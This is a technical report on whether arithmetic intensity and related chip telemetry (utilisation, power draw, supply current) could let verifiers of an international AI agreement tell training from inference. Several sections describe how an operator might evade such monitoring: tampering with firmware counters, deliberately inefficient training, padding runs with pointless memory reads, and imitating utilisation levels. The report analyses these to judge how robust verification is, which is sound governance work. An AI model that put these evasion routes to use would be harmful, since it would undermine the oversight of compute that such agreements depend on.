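# Arithmetic intensity as a way to tell AI training from inference

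## The verification question and the argument from memory traffic

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a computation performs for each byte it moves between a chip's main memory and its arithmetic units. Programmers use it to find out what limits the speed of their code. Researchers in AI governance are interested in using it, and similar measurements, to work out what a data centre full of AI chips is doing. Training a new language model tends to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, while running a finished model for a few users (called inference) mostly keeps its memory busy. An inspector who could see only the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic might therefore be able to tell the two apart. The *intensity cue* means concluding "training" from high intensity and "inference" from low intensity.

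### Why an agreement would need the distinction

Proposals for international limits on AI often restrict training but not inference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By their figures, the publicly released models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both exceed the limit. People could keep using existing models, because the agreement is meant to stop new capabilities without giving up current AI's applications. Any group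 of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Monitoring there "starts with discerning" whether the chips run existing models or train new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Counting chips does not show whether they are being used for training or inference, since the same H100 can do either. Switching them off would rule out a violation, because a chip drawing no power cannot contribute to one, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But they also note that AI chips could be creating a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. In *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposed agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) keep complete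 shutdown as a last resort. They expect reliable checks on chip activity to make adoption more likely, because permitted work could continue. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and four include measurement from outside the chip.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust a rival to do the same, since limiting only itself could leave it at a disadvantage. The *verifier* is the party that checks compliance, and the *operator* is the party that runs the chips. In the arrangement described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the operator declares what each chip is running, and the verifier, who does not believe the declaration, has to check that the chip runs nothing else.

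Domestic rules raise a milder version of the problem. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that regulating training requires regulators to be able to tell when it happens.

### Why the verifier would rather not read the code

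An inspector could read the programs that the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart say this takes little new technology, but it exposes secrets. Access to code in an AI data centre can mean access to the model's weights and architecture. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information, in some of the futures where states would want verification, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that could protect models, data and code, especially from theft. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also raise concerns about companies' trade secrets and the danger that governments might use monitoring hardware for surveillance.

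A more discreet method is to re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and report only whether the results match. But the operator still has to give its code to that data centre, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to establish one that neither side suspects of leaking.

Verifiers would ideally rely on high-level measures of chip activity, such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the cores are. Counts of operations and bytes are also measures of this kind. A verifier can use them to learn how much arithmetic a chip did without learning which numbers it multiplied. However, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that collecting and analysing some kinds of metadata could still expose details of a customer's data.

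### What the chip is doing

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called *weights*, arranged in matrices. Training sets the weights, and inference uses them without changing them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Software splits the input text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.

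An AI chip has many small processing cores suited to multiplying matrices, and a *main memory* that holds the model's weights. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, and the later H200 has 141. The storage right next to the cores is far smaller, so the chip must read the weights from main memory again for each pass through a large model. A model too big for one chip is split across several.

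A *forward pass* is one run through the whole model. The chip multiplies each token's numbers by one weight matrix after another and produces a probability for every possible next token. In an ordinary model, each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per weight.

Inference has two phases. In *prefill*, the chip can process all the tokens in the user's prompt in one forward pass, because they are available from the start. It can then fetch each weight once and use it for every token. *Decoding* produces the answer, normally one token per pass, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Every pass fetches the weights again, along with the *KV cache*, which holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens.

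If a single user sends a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer, multiplying by the weights takes about the same amount of arithmetic in prefill as in decoding. But prefill can read the weights from memory once, while decoding reads them about 1,000 times. SemiAnalysis' *Benchmark metrics*, a glossary from a chip research firm, accordingly describes prefill as usually *compute-bound* (arithmetic limits its speed) and decoding as usually *memory-bound* (memory bandwidth limits its speed).

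A *training step* begins with a forward pass over a large batch of text whose next tokens are already known. A *backward pass* then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error, which takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Finally, software called the optimiser performs the *weight update*, shifting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A training run repeats these steps many times. As in prefill, all the text is available in advance, so thousands of tokens can share each reading of the weights.

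### Six premises

The case for the intensity cue then goes as follows.

1. Decoding is memory-bound.
2. A training step is compute-bound.
3. The inference that an agreement permits consists mostly of such decoding.
4. A training run consists mostly of such steps.
5. A verifier can observe the difference.
6. An operator cannot remove the difference cheaply.

If all six hold, long stretches of high intensity point to training and long stretches of low intensity point to permitted use.

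Premises 1 and 2 are engineering claims whose truth depends on the chip. Whether memory or arithmetic sets the limit depends on how the computation's intensity compares with the chip's *ridge point*, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. Premises 3 and 4 describe how companies divide their chip time, which can change within a year or two. Prefill already weakens premise 3. A service that reads long documents and writes short summaries does mostly prefill, so its chips could show high intensity without doing any training. Reinforcement learning weakens premise 4 because it is a kind of training that includes decoding. The model first generates text (a *rollout*) by decoding, and a score for that text then guides the weight update.

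If permitted inference often runs at high arithmetic intensity, the verifier gets false alarms that it has to investigate or learn to ignore. If training can run at low intensity, the verifier misses a prohibited run.

The cue could still be useful if it worked in only one direction. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which the operator shows that the chip-hours without a verified innocent use are too few to add up to a forbidden run. For this, low intensity only has to be good evidence against training, and high-intensity work could be left to some other check. This use depends heavily on premises 2, 4 and 6, because it clears a chip on the assumption that training seldom looks like decoding. Premises 1 and 3 would mainly affect how many chip-hours the cue could clear.

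Premise 5 is harder to satisfy than it first appears. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100 already has performance counters for floating-point operations and memory accesses, which are roughly the two quantities in the ratio. But the manufacturer designed those counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for metering a chip whose owner is hostile. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) includes a worse case, in which the operator may have altered both the host computer and the chip's firmware, so the verifier can't trust readings from either. A sensor clamped to a power cable avoids this problem because the verifier can own it, but it measures current, from which the verifier can only estimate what the cores and the memory are doing.

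What counts as cheap in premise 6 depends on who is paying. If a disguise made a training run much more expensive, a company renting chips might give up on it, while a government that wanted the model for strategic reasons might still use it.

### Who has proposed the cue, and how confidently

The six premises are a reconstruction of the argument. Published proposals use the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic as one of several clues, and they mostly measure a related quantity rather than intensity itself.

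Heim and colleagues wrote about cloud companies, which already collect technical data on their customers' work and could classify it to support regulation. They expected a frontier-scale training run in 2024 to stand out by its tens of thousands of chips, a fairly constant rate of arithmetic, characteristic patterns of communication between chips, and little traffic with the outside internet. In a longer table of usable data, they list core utilisation and memory-bandwidth utilisation together, and they contrast training, where core use tends to stay constant, with inference, where it tends to vary. They also describe large AI workloads as heavy users of memory bandwidth, so on their account only the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, not heavy memory traffic alone, could mark a chip as doing inference.

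Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably develop such classifiers, but their evidence is indirect. Earlier classifiers had distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but they were tested on few hardware configurations and mostly on data the researchers had generated themselves. A 5% error rate may also be too high when a false positive means a report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues expect signatures to drift as architectures and training algorithms change. They also expect some customers to disguise their workloads by deliberately under-using memory or computation, though the cost might deter them.

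Scher and Thiergart, who had well-resourced states in mind as opponents, are less confident. They list chip utilisation, the operations a chip performs as a share of its maximum, under "speculative differences" between training and inference. They explicitly link utilisation to memory. Memory bandwidth limits decoding more and computation limits prefill more, so utilisation and power draw should be higher in prefill, and inference might show distinctive fluctuations. They rate the method's feasibility as medium and say that an operator could probably defeat it by making training less efficient, at a cost the relevant states could afford. They have more confidence in recording a baseline of approved work while an inspector has temporary access to the code, and comparing later measurements with it.

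Utilisation also differs from intensity. If a chip spends half its time waiting for the network, its utilisation halves but its ratio of operations to bytes stays the same.

The outlook had improved little by April 2026. Ansari's taxonomy rates workload classification as deployable now where operators cooperate, but its robustness against evasion has not been demonstrated. Ansari repeats the 95% figure as accuracy in identifying training, which is more than Heim and colleagues claim for it. Ansari also warns that classification works only while training and inference have distinct computational signatures, and that the two may become harder to separate as they converge architecturally.

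Experiments against deliberate evasion followed within months. Rahman and Tajdari come closest to using intensity by name. One layer of features in their classifier is meant to pick out workloads in a training-like region of arithmetic intensity, but those features, average power and average utilisation, are proxies for the ratio. A second layer uses patterns over time to classify the workloads in that region that are still ambiguous. The later stage of the classifier drops the average levels, partly so that an operator cannot evade it by imitating a particular level of use.

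Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, look instead for a brief dip in the chip's supply current at the weight update. This dip can remain visible even when inference runs before and after it. Kimpson adapts their features to compare a chip's current with recordings of its declared work, and leaves the size of the current out of the comparison.

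## Arithmetic intensity and the ridge point of a chip

Testing whether decoding is memory-bound and a training step is compute-bound requires comparing the arithmetic intensity of each with the chip's ridge point. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte moved to or from main memory. For example, adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers takes one addition for every six bytes moved (two numbers read and one written, at two bytes each), which is an intensity of about 0.17 FLOP per byte.

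Arithmetic intensity depends on the level of memory at which one counts the bytes. An AI chip has small, fast memories (caches) between its main memory and its cores, and a core that finds its data in a cache causes no traffic to main memory. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) called the ratio at main memory "operational intensity", because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between the processor and its cache. SemiAnalysis now treats the two names as synonyms, but warns that a figure in FLOP per byte means little unless one states the level of memory. For large language models, main memory is the natural choice because it holds the weights.

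### The roofline model

A chip can usually fetch the data for the next part of a job while it works on the current part, so the job takes about as long as the slower of the two activities. The arithmetic takes at least the number of operations divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s. The memory traffic takes at least the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. Dividing the operations by the longer of these two times gives the formula of Williams and colleagues:

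attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph with intensity along the bottom and FLOP/s up the side, this limit rises in a straight line and then levels off. The corner is the ridge point, where intensity times bandwidth equals the peak rate.

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory and perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (989 TFLOP/s), so it has to perform about 295 operations per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. At an intensity of 30 operations per byte, it can reach only about 100 TFLOP/s, a tenth of its peak, however good the software is.

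### Multiplying tokens by weights

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying tokens by weight matrices. Suppose that a chip processes T tokens together and that each token is a list of d numbers. The tokens then form a T-by-d matrix, which the chip multiplies by a d-by-d matrix of weights. The result has Td numbers, each of which takes d multiplications and about d additions, so the total is 2Td² operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip reads 2Td bytes of tokens and 2d² bytes of weights, and writes 2Td bytes of results. Hence:

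intensity = 2Td² / (4Td + 2d²) = Td / (2T + d)

When T is much smaller than d, the 2T in the denominator hardly matters and the intensity is about T, because each weight takes up two bytes and each token needs two operations with it. A single token gives an intensity of about 1, and a hundred tokens give nearly 100.

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives two examples with d = 8,192. With 128 tokens, the intensity is 124.1, slightly below the ridge point of 138.9 for the V100, a chip from 2017. With 8,192 tokens, the intensity is 2,730, far above the ridge point.

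As T grows, the intensity approaches d/2, so the limit is low for narrow matrices. At d = 8,192, a multiplication needs about 320 tokens to reach the H100's ridge point. At d = 1,024, it needs about 700. At d = 512, it can't reach the ridge point with any number of tokens, because its intensity stays below 256.

The formula also assumes that every number crosses between memory and chip exactly once. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* notes that programs often read the same input several times, which lowers the real intensity. This is hard to avoid in large multiplications, because the chip has to split the matrices into tiles that fit in its fastest storage and load some pieces repeatedly. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a formula for the resulting intensity, which is about 85 FLOP per byte for a tile of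 256 by 128 results. If a cache serves all the repeated reads, the intensity at main memory is still 2,730 in the larger of NVIDIA's two cases. A verifier's counter would therefore give very different readings depending on which side of the cache it measured.

### The ridge points of particular chips

The ridge points below follow from the makers' figures for peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth. All are in FLOP per byte.

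| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point, 16-bit | Ridge point, 8-bit | Ridge point, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | 306 | – |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | – |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 | – |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 | 74 | – |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 563 | 1,125 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

The H20 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. It does much less arithmetic per second than the H100 but has slightly more memory bandwidth. Its row uses commonly reported specifications. The B200 is from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and Rubin is the generation after that.

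Data sheets are easy to misread. NVIDIA lists a 16-bit rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, but that rate applies only to "sparse" matrices, in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. The rate for ordinary matrices is half that, according to a footnote in the data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024). Anyone who missed the footnote would put the ridge point at 591 and call many compute-bound jobs memory-bound. NVIDIA's page for eight-chip B200 servers lists 36,000 TFLOP/s, which must also be halved and comes to 2,250 per chip for ordinary matrices. NVIDIA (2026) lists the server's bandwidth as 64 TB/s, or 8 TB/s per chip.

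Chips with the same name can also have different ridge points. According to NVIDIA (2021), the A100 with 40 GB of memory has the same arithmetic rate as the 80 GB version but only 1.555 TB/s of bandwidth, so its ridge point is 201 instead of 153. Rubin's bandwidth changed several times before the chip shipped. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA advertised 13 TB/s in 2025 and then raised its target. A preliminary specification from NVIDIA gives 22 TB/s, which would have put the ridge point at about 182. SemiAnalysis expected early chips to have closer to 20 TB/s because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the target, and NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s.

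Real chips also fall short of their specifications. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that H100s and B200s usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak arithmetic. This would lower an H100's ridge point to around 235–250 if its memory ran at full rated speed, but memory tends to fall short too, which raises the ridge point again. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives an illustrative chip that reaches 72% of its rated arithmetic and 75% of its rated bandwidth, which lowers its ridge point only from about 313 to 300. A verifier should probably treat any ridge point from a data sheet as uncertain by 10 or 20%.

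### The number format moves both sides of the comparison

Chips can store and multiply numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take less memory and the chip can multiply more of them per second. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the bytes and leaves the number of operations unchanged, so the intensity doubles. On most of the chips in the table, the peak rate also doubles, which doubles the ridge point.

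Switching both the weights and the arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the arithmetic intensity and the chip's ridge point, so the number of tokens needed to become compute-bound barely changes. How To Scale Your Model puts that number at about 240 in 16-bit and 243 in 8-bit for a large matrix multiplication on Google's TPU v5e chip. If the weights are in 8 bits but the chip still calculates in 16, only the intensity doubles, and 120 tokens are enough. Operators have good reason to use this mixed arrangement for inference, since it shrinks the model without requiring 8-bit arithmetic.

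On Rubin the changes don't cancel, because its 8-bit rate is more than four times its 16-bit rate. For a small number of tokens T, the intensity is about T in 16-bit numbers, 2T in 8-bit numbers and 4T in 4-bit numbers. Dividing the ridge points by 1, 2 and 4 shows that a large multiplication on Rubin needs roughly 210 tokens to become compute-bound in 16 bits, but about 455 in either 8 or 4 bits.

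A verifier can calculate a workload's arithmetic intensity by counting operations and bytes, but also needs to know the number format to tell which side of the ridge point the workload is on. For example, an H100 running at 400 FLOP per byte is compute-bound in 16-bit arithmetic but memory-bound in 8-bit.

### One job, two labels

Whether a computation is memory-bound depends on both the workload and the chip. For example, a 16-bit multiplication with 250 tokens and d = 8,192 has an intensity of about 236. With the same software and data, it is memory-bound on an H100 but compute-bound on an H200, which has the same peak arithmetic rate and faster memory.

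A new chip can also turn a compute-bound job into a memory-bound one. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same peak memory bandwidth. The second had slightly more than four times the arithmetic rate of the first, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4. A program with an intensity of 2 would have been compute-bound on the first processor and memory-bound on the second.

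The H20 is the extreme case in the table. With 50 tokens, the same multiplication has an intensity of about 49, which limits an H100 to 17% of its peak, while an H20 could run at its full peak. The two chips would be almost equally fast (about 165 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 148 for the H20), but a monitor would find the H100's arithmetic units mostly idle and the H20's fully busy.

The label is also less useful for jobs close to the ridge point. At an intensity of 236, an H100 can still reach 80% of its peak, so it would be hard to distinguish from a compute-bound chip. Intensity can separate training from decoding only when decoding is well below the ridge point and training is well above it.

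Splitting a model across eight H100s does not change the ridge point, because together they have eight times the arithmetic throughput and eight times the memory bandwidth of one. However, traffic between the chips can also limit performance, and arithmetic intensity calculated from main-memory traffic does not measure it.

### Utilisation, MFU, power and total operations

Since most of the published proposals rely on proxies for intensity, it matters how far each proxy can depart from it.

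**Core utilisation**, the share of its maximum arithmetic rate that a chip achieves, can be very low even when intensity is high. In an example from NVIDIA, a program with a single thread (one sequence of instructions) reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. Its intensity is 1,000 FLOP per byte, but nearly all of the chip is idle. Poor code can have a similar effect. Williams and colleagues calculated that, on the older AMD processor, a program without two standard kinds of optimisation could reach at most 2.2 billion of a possible 17.6 billion operations per second, even at high intensity. For this reason, OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* page describes a chart with intensity on one axis and the FLOP/s a program achieves on the other.

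High utilisation is good evidence of fairly high intensity, but low utilisation is compatible with any intensity. Under the roofline formula, a chip can reach a given share of its peak only if the intensity is at least that share of the ridge point. An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic must therefore have an intensity of at least 118. A verifier should also check how a tool defines utilisation, because some tools report the share of time in which the chip was running any program, and a memory-bound program can keep that figure at 100%.

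**Model FLOP utilisation (MFU)** counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass to save memory and calculate them again during the backward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit of arithmetic and a backward pass takes two, repeating the forward pass brings the total to four, of which MFU counts three. Google multiplied older figures for NVIDIA's Megatron training software by 0.75 to make this correction. A chip performing arithmetic at 60% of its peak would then have an MFU of 45%. Wasted arithmetic widens the gap further. For example, Google Cloud notes that parts of gpt-oss-120B are too narrow for the grids in which Google's chips multiply, so the chips fill the remaining space with zeros. A verifier can't work out MFU from hardware counters alone, because the calculation also requires knowledge of the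 model.

**Power draw** depends on both arithmetic and memory traffic. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that reading 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures come from an old manufacturing process, and the memory in current AI chips uses less energy per byte, but moving data still takes a lot of energy. To a first approximation, a chip's power is a fixed amount, plus the energy per operation times the operations per second, plus the energy per byte times the bytes per second. A memory-bound chip may therefore draw a lot of power. A power meter measures only the total, which isn't enough to work out both rates, so quite different intensities can produce the same reading.

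**Total operations** determine whether a job exceeds a treaty limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Intensity does not measure the size of a job, so a millisecond-long multiplication can have the same intensity as a months-long training run. A verifier therefore also needs to know how many chips were running and for how long. At 40% of peak, 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations.

### Averages over a second or an hour

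The matrix formula gives the intensity of one operation, but a model uses many kinds of operation. NVIDIA lists 315 FLOP per byte for one large matrix multiplication, less than 10 for layer normalisation (which rescales each token's numbers) and 0.25 for a function that sets negative numbers to zero. In an example from an NVIDIA talk, making the arithmetic-limited parts of a model six times faster made the whole model less than twice as fast, because the memory-limited parts took as long as before.

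A monitor that reads its counters once a second, or once an hour, reports the total operations divided by the total bytes, which can be misleading. Suppose an H100 spends half of each second on a multiplication with an intensity of 2,730 and the other half on an operation with an intensity of 1, both as fast as the roofline allows. The first half contributes nearly all the operations and the second nearly all the bytes, so the average is about 267, although neither operation has an intensity near that. This average is just below the ridge point, so a simple test would label the chip memory-bound, even though arithmetic was the limit half the time. Utilisation would help distinguish this mixture from a uniform job at 267, because the uniform job could reach 90% of peak, while the mixture reaches only 50%.

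Averages over longer intervals can hide more. If the same chip ran the multiplication for six minutes and the low-intensity operation for the other 54, its average intensity for the hour would be about 33. An inspector who saw only that figure might think the chip had been decoding all hour.

But even an hourly average limits how many operations the chip can have performed. The total equals the average intensity times the bytes moved, and the chip's bandwidth limits the bytes moved. At an average of 33 operations per byte, an H100 can't have exceeded about 11% of its peak over the hour, whatever mixture of work it was running. A thousand such chips would need at least 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, compared with 12 days at full speed. For compute accounting, this limit may be more useful than labeling the work as training or inference, because it holds even if the operator adds pointless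 memory reads to make training look like inference. The extra reads lower the average intensity, but they also use up bandwidth that the training run needs.

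## Why decoding for a few requests is memory-bound

Nearly all the bytes that a decoding pass moves come from the weights and the KV cache. Requests served together can share one read of the weights, but the pass must still read each request's cache.

### Reading the weights

When a chip serves B requests in one pass, it multiplies one token from each request by the weights. For a model with P weights of w bytes each, the pass takes 2PB operations and reads wP bytes, so the intensity is 2B/w. For 16-bit weights this is B, as in the matrix formula for a small number of tokens.

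Decoding a single request takes about 1 FLOP per byte, a figure that *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also derives. The paper compares five small devices, such as laptops and the Raspberry Pi 5, with ridge points between 9 and 38 FLOPs per byte. Decoding for one user is memory-bound even on these devices, and it falls much further below the H100's ridge point of 295.

### Reading the KV cache

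Attention is the part of each layer that relates a new token to the earlier ones. The layer divides this work among several *heads*. For each head, the chip calculates a list of numbers, called a query, from the new token. The KV cache holds two more lists for every earlier token, a key and a value. The chip multiplies the query by each key to score that token's relevance, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores.

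If the query, key and value each have 128 numbers, scoring one earlier token takes 128 multiplications and about 128 additions. Adding that token's value to the total takes the same number, so one head needs about 512 operations per earlier token. The key and value together contain 256 numbers, or 512 bytes in 16-bit format, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte.

Batching more requests does not raise the arithmetic intensity of attention, because each request has its own conversation and therefore its own cache. Eight requests need eight times as many operations, but also eight times as many bytes. Yun, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The New LLM Bottleneck*, conclude that the intensity of attention is fixed by the model's architecture, whatever the batch size. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) adds that context length does not affect it either.

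Grouped-query attention can raise attention's intensity by letting several query heads share one key and one value. The chip then reads the shared keys and values once for the whole group. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) shows that the intensity at long contexts is about equal to the number of query heads per key-value head. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, which gives an intensity of about 8.

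DeepSeek's models raise the intensity of attention much further with multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list per token and uses it as both key and value for all the query heads. The formula of Zadouri and colleagues gives an intensity of about twice the number of query heads, or 256 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 128. Yun and colleagues get about 200, partly because they also count the memory traffic for the intermediate scores. Both figures are not far below the H100's ridge point, and the higher one is above the H200's ridge point of 206, so this kind of attention is no longer clearly memory-bound.

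### The combined formula

Adding the weights and the attention together gives the intensity of a whole decoding pass:

intensity = B(2P + aS) / (wP + cBS)

- B is the number of requests in the pass.
- P is the number of weights, and w is the number of bytes per weight.
- S is the context length, meaning the number of earlier tokens in each request.
- a is the number of attention operations per token of context.
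- c is the number of bytes of KV cache per token of context.

The formula leaves out some small items, such as the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and 80 layers. Each layer has 64 query heads, with 512 operations per head, so a is 512 × 64 × 80, or about 2.6 million FLOP. Each layer also has 8 key-value heads, with 512 bytes per head, so c is 512 × 8 × 80, or about 328,000 bytes.

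At a context of 8,192 tokens, each request needs 140 billion operations for the weights and 21.5 billion for attention. The chip reads 140 GB of weights once, plus 2.7 GB of cache for each request. For one request, the intensity is 161.5/142.7, or about 1.1 FLOP per byte. For eight requests, the operations rise to 1,292 billion but the bytes rise only to 161.5 GB, so the intensity is 8.

An H100 can use at most 0.4% of its peak arithmetic rate at an intensity of 1.1, and 2.7% at an intensity of 8. The model needs more than one H100, and on four of them at full bandwidth, a pass for one request would take 10.7 milliseconds to read its data and 0.04 milliseconds to do its arithmetic. For eight requests, reading would take 12.1 milliseconds and arithmetic 0.33 milliseconds. Serving seven more requests would therefore take only 13% more time, which gives operators a strong incentive to use larger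 batches.

Decoding for a few requests is memory-bound even on an H20, whose ridge point of 37 is lower than the H100's. Eight requests could use at most 22% of the H20's peak arithmetic.

### Longer contexts

The formula is an average of two intensities, 2B/w for the weights and a/c for attention, weighted by the bytes each requires. For Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format, the two intensities are B and 8. A longer context increases attention's share of the bytes, which raises the average towards 8 if there are fewer than eight requests, lowers it towards 8 if there are more, and has no effect if there are exactly eight.

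By Patel and Singh's figures, a single request with 131,072 tokens of context has 42.9 GB of cache. Decoding it has an arithmetic intensity of 2.6, which is more than twice the intensity at 8,192 tokens but still less than 1% of the H100's ridge point.

This is why larger batches raise the intensity of decoding at short contexts but hardly change it at very long ones, as *QuantSpec* (Tiwari, Xi and colleagues, 2025) finds. *Wavefront Decoding* (Ha and Kim, 2026) calculates that the intensity of decoding with Ouro-2.6B, a small model without grouped heads, can't exceed 13.3 at 1,024 tokens of context or 2.5 at 8,192, however many requests the chip serves at once. Grouped heads raise the limit for Llama 3 70B to about 60 at 8,192 tokens, though a chip would need a very large batch to get near it.

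### Weights in fewer bits

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts w from 2 bytes to 0.5. The arithmetic usually stays in 16 bits, so the ridge point does not change. The table compares the formula's results for Llama 3 70B at 8,192 tokens with the H100's 16-bit ridge point.

| Storage format | Intensity, 1 request | Usable share of peak | Intensity, 8 requests | Usable share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
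| 16-bit weights and cache | 1.1 | 0.4% | 8.0 | 2.7% |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit cache | 2.2 | 0.8% | 14.1 | 4.8% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit cache | 4.3 | 1.5% | 22.9 | 7.7% |
| 4-bit weights and cache | 4.5 | 1.5% | 32.0 | 10.8% |

Compressing the weights nearly quadruples the intensity for one request, because the weights account for almost all the bytes. Compressing the cache as well makes little difference for one request but a substantial difference for eight. Tiwari and colleagues similarly write that compressing the weights helps more with short contexts, while compressing the cache helps more with long ones.

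Even the most compressed version in the table leaves about nine-tenths of the H100's arithmetic capacity unused. Serving eight requests instead of one raises intensity eightfold, and storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 raises it fourfold, so the two together raise it 32-fold. A verifier who measured an intensity of 32 could not tell whether the chip was serving eight requests from a 4-bit model or 32 from a 16-bit one.

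The speed gained from compression also depends on the software. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a model with 7 billion weights on an L4, a small NVIDIA chip with a tenth of the H100's bandwidth. One pass took 62.3 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, it took 59.4, 45.2 or 17.4 milliseconds, depending on the program used. Only the fastest program came close to the fourfold speedup expected from reading a quarter of the bytes.

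### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A typical layer of DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts and sends each token to eight. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P in the formula's numerator becomes the number of weights that a single token uses. In the denominator, P becomes the number of weights that the chip has to read, which includes every expert that at least one token needs. For one request, the two numbers are equal, so the intensity from the weights is 1 in 16-bit format, as in an ordinary model.

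Mixture-of-experts models differ from ordinary models starting with the second request, which mostly needs different experts from the first. If eight tokens chose eight experts each at random, their 64 choices in each layer would include about 57 different experts. The chip would have to read all 57 and would use each for an average of 1.1 tokens. The intensity of the expert layers would therefore be about 1.1, compared with 8 for the same batch in an ordinary model.

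Real tokens are not routed to experts at random, but they still spread widely across them. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens activated 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 activated 95%. According to *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), the time a layer takes at moderate batch sizes is roughly proportional to the number of different experts the batch activates. Once a batch activates all of them, each of DeepSeek-R1's experts handles on average one thirty-second of the tokens, so it takes thousands of requests to make these layers compute-bound.

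These requests can be spread across chips. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the example of a Qwen model whose 128 experts sit on 64 chips, two on each. Each chip processes the tokens routed to its two experts from anywhere in the system. The relevant batch size for the expert layers is therefore the whole system's, and an inspector could not work it out from the requests assigned to a single chip.

DeepSeek-R1 combines experts, which lower intensity, with the high-intensity attention described above, which raises it. Its attention performs about 17 million FLOP and reads about 70,000 bytes per token of context. With 16-bit weights, a single request has an intensity of about 2.9 at 8,192 tokens of context and 28 at 131,072. The latter is ten times the intensity of Llama 3 70B at the same length, but it still limits an H100 to 9% of its peak.

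### What measurements on H100s found

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, served with the program vLLM on an H100 NVL, which has a ridge point of 214. During decoding with one to eight requests at a time, the chip's performance counters showed the large matrix multiplications running at 7.9% of peak arithmetic on average. These multiplications reached 92% in prefill. Memory ran at about 64% of its peak during decoding, and 70–84% of the delay in issuing instructions came from waiting for data. *SARATHI* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) had described the same contrast between prefill and decoding on an earlier generation of chips.

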